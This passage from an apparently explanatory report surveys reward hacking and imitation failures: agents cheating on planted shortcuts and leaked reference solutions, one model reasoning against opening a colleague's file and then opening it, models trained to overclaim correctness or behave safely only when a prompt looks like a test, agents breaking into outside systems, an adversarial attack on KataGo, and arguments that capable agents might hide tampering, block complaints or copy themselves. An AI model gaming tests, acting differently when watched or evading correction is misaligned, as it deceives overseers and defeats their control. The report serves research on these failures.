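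The same kind of search can damage a real machine. DeepMind researchers and physicists in Lausanne trained a policy to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a device that holds hot plasma for nuclear fusion research. The policy kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had not thought possible. But it partly used coils meant for another purpose, which an engineer would have avoided without being told, and this mechanically strained the machine. Martin Riedmiller, one of the researchers, recalls that the physicists agreed the control strategy was new and asked the team never to use it again.

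The tokamak policy was therefore both a discovery and a failure. The team then took the coils out of the policy's control and retrained it, and the new policy controlled the plasma without the strain. But the team could only make this change once they knew which action to forbid.

### Reward hacking in systems that start from human knowledge

Systems that have learned from people can also exploit such tricks. A Minecraft agent in the collection first learned by imitating online videos of human play, then trained with RL to obtain particular items. A glitch in the game could make an item appear in the player's inventory without being crafted. The item was useless, but it triggered the reward. The agent learned to use the glitch and so never made the real crafting table it needed for better tools. A version that had imitated only the first few minutes of human games did not learn to do this.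 The researchers think it had a stronger tendency to craft basic tools properly, because people do this constantly early in the game. How well human examples protect against an exploit may therefore depend on how often they show the proper method.

In another NetHack experiment, researchers trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down, and rewarded it for what a language model judged to be progress. The agent appeared to succeed in 40% of games, where earlier methods had often failed, but it had stayed on the first level. There it killed and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which made monsters look like other characters at random. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted this as success. Earlier algorithms had not found this exploit. The researchers suspect that the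 language model's guidance had made the agent better at exploring, which would mean that human knowledge helped it find the loophole.

Language models can also mislead other language models. The ACES system was designed to collect programming puzzles for every combination of skills. One model wrote the puzzles, and a second labelled the skills each puzzle required. In one test, the first model added comments listing skills that the code did not need, and the second copied them into its labels. The collection looked varied but consisted mostly of irrelevant code. The researchers corrected this by hiding the comments from the second model.

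A team at OpenAI trained a language model too long on a reward for positive writing. Whatever story it began with, the model steered it towards a wedding party. In at least one case, it ended the story and started a new one about a wedding. Paul Christiano, who led the team, suggests that the program scoring the text classified weddings as positive with more confidence than other happy events.

### How often current models cheat

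Tests with planted opportunities to cheat give a better idea of how often AI systems cheat than anecdotes do. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine AI agents challenging tasks in ten categories. Most tasks came with a clue leading to material that an honest worker would not use. For example, an agent had to work out where a photograph was taken from its visual details, while a file elsewhere on the computer contained the answer. Trying to read the file counted as cheating, but coming across the clue did not.

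The table gives results for five of the agents, as percentages. The overall figure averages all ten categories.

| Agent | Mathematical research | Office work | Board games | Software | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92 | 100 | 2 | 10 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90 | 55 | 25 | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95 | 100 | 82 | 0 | 72 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98 | 55 | 100 | 15 | 78 |

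An agent's behavior in one kind of task is a poor guide to its behavior in another. Fable 5.1 cheated in every office task and almost never in board games. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports the same problem in tests with 21 games, where models' behavior varied even between exploits of the same type. The software that connects a model to its tools can also affect how often it cheats. When Phan and colleagues moved Muse Spark 1.3 from its maker's software to a general-purpose alternative, its average cheating rate, excluding one category, rose from 42% to 97%.

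Most of these tasks relied on the agent to recognise what honest work meant, as a person taking a test at a job interview would. Telling agents to do their own work often reduced cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it. Lack of understanding does not fully explain the cheating. While designing a protein, Claude Opus 5 wrote that using a colleague's work would misrepresent its abilities and that it should not look at it, then opened the colleague's file in its next action.

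The rates depend heavily on the wording of the task. In a chess test, replacing one sentence of the instructions sharply reduced cheating. Phan and colleagues also warn that a low score means only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, looked instead for cheating in ordinary tests of ability. They used language models to examine the records of 3,810 passing runs. A run counted as a violation only if the record showed that the agent had knowingly used an improper shortcut in a way that bore on the grade. Violations most often involved a reference solution that the test's designers had accidentally left accessible to the agent.

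On one set of programming tasks, the share with a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better-behaved models, because access to past solutions and the internet varied between tests.

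GPT-6 Astra also had a cheating rate of zero on CheatBench's software tasks, yet it cheated in 47% of cases overall. This may be because developers have trained models not to use well-known programming shortcuts, and that training carries over only partly to other work. If so, a falling cheating rate on a familiar test would be weak evidence that models will cheat less in new situations.

None of these figures isolates the effect of reward training. The closest comparison is in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), where DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by large-scale RL, exploited flaws in 13.9% of cases. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the rate for the related model DeepSeek-V3 was 0.6%. This suggests that RL may have increased cheating in one family of models. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose training also included RL, had a rate of zero in the same test, so reward training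 does not always produce a high rate.

Rates of reward hacking from different tests cannot be combined into a single rate. The evaluator METR found reward hacking in 30.4% of runs by OpenAI's o3 on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another. One possible reason for the difference is that o3 could see how the first set was scored.

### When one exploit leads to others

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments, presented at a 2026 conference, in which reward exploits resembled a general skill more than a set of separate tricks, which makes reward hacking harder to contain. The researchers trained language models by RL in four settings with deliberate loopholes. In one, the models answered questions and reported whether their answers were correct, but the researchers seldom checked the reports, and the models learned to claim that they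 were always correct. In another, harmful requests were written in one style when they resembled a test and in another when they resembled ordinary use, and the models learned to behave safely only when the style suggested a test.

Learning one exploit often helped a model use or discover others. When the researchers trained a second model to imitate the first, it learned the exploits too. A developer who trains a model to imitate a reward-trained one, instead of using reward training, may therefore copy its cheating along with its skill. The researchers planted the loopholes, so the experiments do not show how often ordinary training contains such flaws.

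Phan and colleagues cite two further experiments with the same pattern. In a 2024 study, models rewarded for simple forms of gaming went on to tamper with their own reward. In a 2026 study from Anthropic, agents trained in deliberately vulnerable environments attacked outside systems in simulated tests to increase their scores.

Incidents have also occurred outside such experiments. Anthropic undid part of a training run after its agents learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. In a more serious case, agents that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards broke into research infrastructure and then into another company's systems. OpenAI's account lists reward gaming as a contributing factor. But any sufficiently capable agent with that much access might do harm, so the incident is stronger evidence about the danger of wide access than about reward training.

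### Imitators that learn the wrong cause

A characteristic failure of imitators is to learn an expert's actions from the wrong cues. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, because that rule is almost always right in the demonstrations.

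Suppose the recordings contain 3,000 images and ten stops, each lasting 30 images. The rule "brake if the brake light is on" is wrong only at the beginning and end of each stop, because the light changes one image after the driver does. That makes 20 mistakes, so the rule is right 99.3% of the time. But a car that follows it will never brake, because the light stays off until the car brakes. No human driver makes this mistake, and nobody who knew only how the demonstrator drives would predict it.

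More information can make a policy trained to imitate an expert perform worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers trained two driving policies in a realistic video game and gave only one of the policies the car's recent path.

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting unseen demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Average distance driven | 145 | 269 |
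| Average number of interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Average number of collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The driving policy with more information predicted the expert's actions better but drove much worse. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in simple video games when they displayed the previous action on the screen, though individual results varied widely. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. Experts usually continue what they were just doing, so a clone can predict them well by repeating the last action.

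The misleading cue can also be an object rather than an action. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a coffee-making robot trained on demonstrations that always show a bowl beside the cup. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, and then reach for the wrong place when someone moves the bowl.

To find the real causes, de Haan and colleagues trained a network that could act on any chosen subset of its inputs. They then tested different subsets, either by asking an expert about situations in which the subsets led to different actions, or by letting the network act on each subset and comparing the rewards. The second method adds a little trial and error to imitation. *GABRIL* (2025) uses another remedy, recording where human demonstrators look and training the clone to attend to the same places.

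Reward-trained systems can suffer from causal confusion too. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study where researchers tried to infer a reward from people's preferences in three robot tasks. Even with many comparisons, the inferred reward could depend on features that merely accompanied what people wanted. The robot hand's reward had a similar fault, because it depended on how a grasp looked from one angle.

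### Copied errors and confident inventions

Language models also copy mistakes directly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that large collections of text contain many factual errors and that base models reproduce them. People expect such mistakes from an imitator. Later training, including RL on human preferences, reduces some of these errors, so in this case training on a reward corrects a fault that came from imitation.

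Invented facts are harder to foresee. When researchers asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Imitation helps explain the confident tone. People usually write down a birthday only if they know it. A model trained on their text learns that a date should follow a question about a birthday, so it can copy how a knowledgeable person answers without knowing the date.

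Teaching a model to give expert answers can lead it to make things up more often if the answers contain facts it has not learned. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which fine-tuning on new information first reduced fabrication and later increased it.

Their own explanation starts from facts that follow no pattern, which a model can know only if it has seen them. It does not depend on errors in the text or on a model copying anyone's style. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of how often the model will meet one that never appeared. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should invent at least about 20% of birthdays. The proof assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. Training on text tends to produce calibrated models. A model that always said "I don't know" would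 invent nothing, but it would imitate human writing very poorly.

Invented facts are a failure of imitation, but Kalai and colleagues blame badly designed rewards for their persistence after later training. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is better than saying "I don't know". They propose telling the model that it will lose points for wrong answers. With a penalty of nine points, a guess that is right half the time earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 9 = −4 points on average, and answering is better than admitting ignorance only when the model is more than 90% sure.

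### A hidden message without reinforcement learning

CycleGAN, an image program, shows that a system can exploit its training objective without RL. Researchers used it to turn aerial photographs into maps and back. It was trained to make maps that another network could not tell from real ones, and to recover the original photograph from each map. A map contains far less detail than a photograph, so CycleGAN learned to hide the missing detail in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see. In one example, black dots on a white roof reappeared in the recovered photograph, although that part of the map looked plain grey.

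Training adjusted the program's networks directly to meet the two aims, one of which was to imitate real maps. The program did not have to discover a reward by trying actions. The result still resembles reward hacking, because the program met both aims without the understanding of buildings and roads that the researchers wanted. Like the CoastRunners boat, it was strongly optimised for a measure that left something out. A developer cannot avoid that risk just by choosing a method other than RL.

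### Which failures people notice

In all these cases, the measure that developers would normally check looked good.

| System | What the usual measure showed | What revealed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners boat | A score 20% above human players | Watching it race |
| NetHack agent | Success in 40% of games | Examining the games |
| Programming agents | Passed tests | Reading the record of each run |
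| Driving clone with recent path | Better prediction of the expert | Letting it drive |
| Language model | A plausible birthday | Knowing the real date |
| CycleGAN | Convincing maps and accurate photographs | Detail reappearing from a blank area |

A reward hack often raises the score, so an unexpectedly good result is a reason to look more closely. A policy that has learned a hack also tends to repeat it, so a few minutes of watching the boat are enough to notice it. A clone's low prediction error doesn't reveal its failures, which may appear only when it acts for itself or reaches an unusual situation, such as a kitchen where the bowl has moved. Developers can find some of these failures in a simulator, if it includes the right situations.

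Greater ability affects the two kinds of failure differently. On matched tasks in CheatBench, newer agents found more of the planted clues than the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and were more likely to use the ones they found. A better imitator should reproduce fewer accidental errors, but it can still rely on the wrong cause if the demonstrations do not distinguish it from the right one.

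Cheating by a capable agent is also harder to recognise than a boat going in circles, because the finished work can look exactly like honest work. Luo and colleagues had two people independently classify 39 passing runs as legitimate passes, unearned passes or deliberate violations. The two disagreed about eight of the runs, even though they had the full records.

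## Tests of whether people can foresee a system's moves, mistakes and reasoning

Forecasting what a system will do is harder than explaining it afterwards, because the forecaster must commit to an answer before the system acts. Few studies ask people to make such forecasts. Most measure something related, such as how often a program picks the move a person would pick, how long a flaw stays hidden from experts, or whether a reader can follow the reasoning behind an answer.

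### Chess programs that copy players of a given strength

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) describes Maia, a family of nine chess networks that imitate players on the website Lichess. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in one rating band, with the bands ranging from 1100 to 1900, and none of them searches before moving. The team measured how often predicted moves matched the players' actual moves on about 500,000 positions for each band. They left out the first moves of each game, which many players know by heart, and moves by players who were almost out of time.

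The study compared Maia with the self-taught Leela and with Stockfish, which then searched using an evaluation rule based on human expertise. The table gives each program's highest rate of matching human moves and the players it matched best.

| Program | Highest match rate | Rating of those players |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, trained on players rated 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |
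| Leela, early in self-play | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, strongest version | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, shallowest search | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, deepest search tested | 41.1% | 1900 |

Within the range of ratings Maia trained on, every version of Maia matched human moves at least as often as the best version of Leela. But Leela's match rate also rose considerably as its self-play continued. As with AlphaGo Zero's two networks, the stronger self-taught player was more human-like. Stockfish did not learn by trial and error, so its low match rate is not evidence about RL.

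Websites often make Stockfish beatable by limiting how far it looks ahead, but the limited versions don't play like weak human players. Deeper versions predicted the moves of players at almost every level better than shallower ones did. Search can also make a program less human-like. Maia's rate of matching human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points when it examined ten continuations before moving.

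Maia was better than Leela at predicting people's good moves and their bad ones, including blunders. A second network predicted whether a person was about to blunder, which the team defined as losing at least 10 percentage points of winning chances in one move. Half of the test positions led to a blunder, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The network was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone, and 71.7% when it also had information such as the players' ratings and remaining time. Versions of Maia did far worse at this task, even though Maia is good at copying people's moves.

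Later programs extended the method. *Maia-2* (2024) replaces the separate networks with one model for all skill levels. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduces Allie, which also imitates how long people think and when they resign. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) tries to model the thinking behind a move and reports a 25% improvement over Maia, its baseline. By 2026, the human-trained version of Chessformer had reached a match rate of 57.1%.

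An imitator might stop resembling people once it leaves familiar positions. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) tested this by having Maia and Leela share a side against Stockfish, with a random choice between their moves at each turn. Maia still showed most of the human biases that the researchers looked for, but it did not share people's reluctance to retreat and moved backwards as readily as Leela.

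### Why a match rate is indirect evidence

All these tests measure how well a program predicts people, whereas the question here is how well people predict the program. The two are the same if spectators simply expect the program to do what they would do, but people can also learn a program's habits. For example, a program that always pushed its leftmost pawn would rarely match a human move, yet anyone could predict its next move after watching a few games.

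Even a perfect copy of human play would have a modest match rate. If players choose one move 60% of the time and another 40%, a program that chooses between them with the same odds matches a player's choice with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. A program that always plays the more common move matches 60% of the time, although it is a less faithful copy. A match rate also counts an equally sensible alternative the same as a losing blunder.

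### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

The best evidence on foreseeing mistakes comes from an attack on KataGo, the leading self-taught Go program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early versions, and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

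The first attacker exploited a loophole in the scoring. It got KataGo to pass while the attacker still had stones inside KataGo's territory. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game, and under the computer rules KataGo got no points for that territory. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search. The researchers blocked it with a hand-written rule about passing, then trained a new attacker against the protected version.

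The new attacker found a more serious error. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a connected ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but plays as if it were safe. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the attacker captures the ring. People can easily teach a novice to avoid this mistake.

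KataGo's search is measured in visits. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than any human, but the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million visits per move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The attacker otherwise plays very badly and loses to amateurs. Training it took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

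Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and repeated the method without a computer's help. Pelrine won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on an online server, and won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other players have since beaten several other Go programs the same way. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to copy.

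KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it to practise and to analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited this weakness. Once people knew about it, they could predict KataGo's failure and cause it at will. Watching the system play well for years was therefore a poor way to learn where it would fail. The weakness was found by trial and error.

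### Repairs that lasted until the next attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon lost almost every game. But when researchers trained the attacker further against the repaired program, it began winning again with a slightly different ring.

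*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this repair and two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's network with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. The table gives the results of new ring attacks on each defended program.

| Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
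|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the rows are not a ranking. Extra search also helped KataGo in some cases. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won only 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

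One attacker found an unrelated error in the December 2023 network. It set up a position where KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit and played as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions prohibited the recapture. This attacker won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits.

After nine rounds of attack and defence, KataGo could beat every earlier attacker, but a new attacker with less than 5% as much training as KataGo still won 81% of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits, KataGo lost only 4% of games to this attacker. To people, the variants of the ring looked much the same and were about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn each one almost separately. A person who saw it handle one variant correctly could not safely assume that it would handle the next.

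### Self-play, network design or missing examples

KataGo's developer suspected that the program's convolutional network design explained its losses. Such a network builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, so it might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that method could fail on large groups. Tseng and colleagues' transformer can compare distant points directly, but it lost too. They concluded that self-play was a likely cause, because a program that trains against itself gains little from exploring positions that both sides misjudge.

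But a program trained only on human games has the same flaw. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks to imitate a million games between strong players on a Go server. They played each network against Wang and colleagues' original attacker in 720 games that began from positions with a ring. The convolutional network lost 70% of the games, and the network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers lost 24%.

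Self-play therefore cannot be the only cause. The network design evidently matters too, though the 24% may be too optimistic, because nobody trained a new attacker against the mixed network. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also resisted the original attacker, losing only 2.5% of games at 512 visits, but a retrained attacker beat it 78% of the time at a much higher visit count. Another likely cause is that large rings are rare in ordinary games, so neither human records nor self-play would give a network much practice with them.

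The imitators also had trouble with ladders, long chases that AlphaGo Zero learned late but that the human players they copied would have learned to read as beginners. Ju and colleagues tested whether the networks' internal representations contained enough information to predict whether a group in a ladder would escape. Half of the groups in the test escaped. The convolutional network's predictions were right 59% of the time and the mixed network's 80%, with uncertain answers counted as wrong.

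These results count against the claim that people can foresee an imitator's failures from their knowledge of human error. The networks had learned only from strong human players, but they misjudged positions that a novice can learn to handle.

### A forecast by the world's best player

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start. Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (2026) reports that he had put his chance of winning at about 10%. He lost the first game and won the other two. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), many experts had predicted that even one win would be a success.

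If Shin meant a 10% chance in each game, his chance of winning at least two out of three was 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. If he meant the whole match, the result was surprising but not extraordinary. One match can't show that the forecast was wrong, and Shin said he wasn't confident he could beat KataGo consistently on the same terms. Still, he had studied the program for months, and other experts also expected it to do better than it did.

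Shin's explanation was that KataGo does not take desperate risks even when it is behind, whereas a person would try something bold. This made its general play in a losing position easier to anticipate than a human opponent's, although most players find its best moves hard to guess.

### How people generalise from a language model's answers

Users of language models also make forecasts, mostly without noticing. Someone who sees a model answer a question about tax law correctly has to decide whether to trust it with a contract. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) studied such judgements in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They showed people whether one question had been answered correctly and asked how likely another was to be answered correctly. They collected about 19,000 examples across 79 tasks.

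People generalised in consistent ways that a program could learn to predict, but the language models often did not perform as people expected. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions that people chose to give them. A strong model's good answers encourage people to use it for more questions, including some it gets wrong, while a weak model's obvious mistakes discourage them from relying on it.

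Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux proposed a reason in *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024): people judge an AI as they would another person. They expect a system that solves a hard problem to solve easier ones, and they lose confidence in it if it fails at something easy. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, how hard a mathematics question was for people had no relation to how well the AI did on it.

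Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that people who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

Language models learned this knowledgeable style mostly from human text, and they can use it without having the knowledge, as with the invented birthdays. Imitation may therefore make their failures harder to foresee. These experiments do not isolate that effect, because the models also had later training, some of it on rewards. A fair test would compare models that have the same knowledge but different ways of speaking.

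### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and readable reasoning

If a model writes out its reasoning before it acts, people might foresee its action by reading that reasoning. This works only if they can understand the text and the model uses it to choose the action.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was an early warning about the first condition. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained it by applying RL directly to a base model, without demonstrations of reasoning. The company rewarded the model for correct answers and for using the required layout. Its score on the 2024 AIME competition problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning was often hard to read and switched between languages, since the reward did not depend on whether a person could follow it.

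For its next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples with readable reasoning, including some R1-Zero outputs that people had tidied up. It then added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance in a separate test. The finished model still scored 79.8% on the same competition. That gain does not measure the effect of the demonstrations alone, because R1 also went through further rounds of fine-tuning and RL.

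The problem continued after R1-Zero. Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) examined 14 reasoning models and found that all except Anthropic's Claude models sometimes wrote unreadable reasoning followed by a clear answer. When Jose made a model answer from the readable parts alone, its accuracy fell by 53%, so the unreadable parts were not simply noise.

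### Reasoning text that does no work

Readable reasoning can also be useless for prediction if the model has already settled on its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this by cutting off a model's reasoning at each token and making it answer immediately. Let p_k be the probability of the model's final answer after k tokens of reasoning, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. Their measure of causal importance is

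CIR = (1/T) × the sum over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. If the model gives its answer a probability of 90% before it has reasoned at all, and this never changes, CIR is zero. CIR is high if the answer becomes likely only near the end.

A second measure, sufficiency, is whether an outside reader could reach the answer from the reasoning. The researchers deleted the answer from the text and gave the rest to another language model, once with the original question and once without it. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if that model gave the same answer both times.

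Researchers applied RL with verifiable rewards to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell in 19 of them and ended below 0.1 in 18. The reasoning's sufficiency fell in 17. On a task of rotating and cropping grids of numbers, for example, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Both measures rose reliably only where RL improved accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

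To find out whether the model needed the reasoning, the team also trained it to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the immediate-answer model did about as well as the reasoning model, scoring 5 percentage points higher on average. On tasks where at least one measure was high, the reasoning model did 18 points better. The reasoning was therefore idle mostly on tasks that the model could learn without it.

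Fine-tuning the model on a few demonstrations before starting RL made a large difference. The team did this for eight tasks on which both measures had been close to zero, using reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers. The figures below are approximate results at the end of RL.

| Demonstrations | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
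| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also improved, from about 30% without demonstrations to 50–63% with larger sets of them. The benefit came from imitating another AI told to explain its steps as if to a student, so it is not evidence that imitating people in particular makes reasoning clearer.

Yu and colleagues also achieved much of this without demonstrations, by adding causal importance or sufficiency to the reward. Rewarding one generally improved the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. Clear reasoning therefore does not depend on imitation, but a reward for correct answers alone does not encourage it. These results do not show whether people would find the improved reasoning useful for forecasting, because the reader in the sufficiency test was a language model.

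### The missing experiment

None of these studies had people forecast the failures of two equally capable systems that differed only in how they learned. Chess would be a practical place to try this. Researchers could train two networks of the same design, one on human games and one by self-play, and choose versions that win equally often against a range of opponents. Players would study the same number of games by each network, without knowing which was which. They would then estimate the probability of each likely move, and of a serious blunder, in new positions.

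A common way to score the forecasts is to take the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives a blunder an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a lower average is better. The test positions would have to include some from outside ordinary play, such as the rings that KataGo misplayed, because people most need to foresee the failures that appear only there.

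Matching the networks' strength is harder. Stopping self-play early gives a weaker program, but early versions of Leela matched human moves far less often than the finished one, so this comparison could make self-play look stranger than it is. Adding search to the imitator would make it stronger but also less human-like. Researchers could run the test at several levels of strength. They could also repeat it after the forecasters had spent weeks with each program, to separate behaviour that is only unfamiliar at first from behaviour that stays hard to predict.

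## Arguments about whether imitation would keep far more capable systems safe

No AI system yet far surpasses people at almost everything, so nobody can test how well people would predict the behaviour of one. Researchers instead reason from how such a system might learn. They disagree about whether imitating people would keep it safe, and about whether an imitator could become that capable.

### The case for learning from experience

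David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitation is approaching its limit. They think developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that can improve a strong system. Human data also cannot contain theorems or technologies that nobody has discovered, and it can pass on mistaken ways of thinking. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. People abandoned such ideas by testing them against the world, and Silver and Sutton want AI to do the same.

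Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated another 100 million by trial and error with a proof checker.

Human judges can also limit what a system discovers. If an expert rewards cake recipes after only reading them, the system cannot learn that an odd-looking recipe tastes good. Silver and Sutton would reward the system based on whether people enjoyed eating the cake. They call such rewards "grounded" because the rewards measure an action's consequences. Other examples are exam results, resting heart rate and the strength of a new material.

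Maximising one such signal would not make a system do whatever its user wants, so they propose a second neural network that calculates the reward:

1. The user states a goal, such as getting fitter.
2. The reward network combines relevant signals, such as heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken.
3. The agent learns by trial and error to increase that combination.
4. The user reports how satisfied they are, and training adjusts the combination accordingly.

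A small amount of human feedback could then direct a large amount of independent learning.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that moving away from human ways of thinking may make AI harder to interpret, and that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. But they also see safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could adapt when equipment fails or when it notices that it is upsetting people. Users could correct a bad reward step by step, for example before an agent told to make paperclips used up the Earth's resources. And experiments in the physical world take time, which might limit how quickly an AI improves itself. This last benefit would be much weaker in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check results quickly.

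### Which reward would be safe?

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make RL agents safe, expects powerful AI to learn in roughly this way but thinks the proposal leaves the main problem unsolved. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes gives examples of how an agent could exploit the fitness reward. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or drug the user to make them sleep longer. An agent rewarded for its user's Spanish exam results could bribe or threaten the examiner.

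Adjusting the combination of signals may not help. These invented figures compare honest coaching with tampering:

| Signal | Honest coaching | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Steps recorded per day | 9,000 | 30,000 |
| Hours of sleep recorded | 7 | 9 |
| Satisfaction reported, out of 10 | 7 | 10 |

Tampering scores higher on every signal, so it earns more reward whatever the weights, as long as higher values count as better. Byrnes compares the range of possible rewards to a snake pit, where a clever way of choosing is useless because every choice is bad.

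Silver and Sutton would answer that a user who finds the step counter in a paint shaker will complain, and the reward will change. Byrnes agrees that such correction works today. Developers train an agent, watch it, switch it off if it misbehaves, and change the reward or the environment. He expects this method to fail once an agent can plan well enough to anticipate the correction. The agent would then treat the complaint as an obstacle, and might hide the tampering or prevent the user from complaining.

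An agent may also pursue something other than its reward. Many RL agents choose plans using a learned estimate of how good the results will be, and this estimate can be wrong in new situations. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although their brains would reward them for taking it. Some people with an addiction take medicine that blocks the reward. An agent might similarly change its own reward, or copy itself to another computer, and a correction afterwards would come too late.

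Byrnes thinks a safe reward probably exists, because human brains also learn from rewards and most people care about others. But he says nobody knows how the brain's reward system produces this concern. He also comes close to endorsing the strict trade-off, arguing that an AI becomes both more capable and more dangerous when it makes long-term plans that people don't understand. Rewarding only what happens in the next hour would reduce the danger, but it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

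### Why a good imitator might not take over

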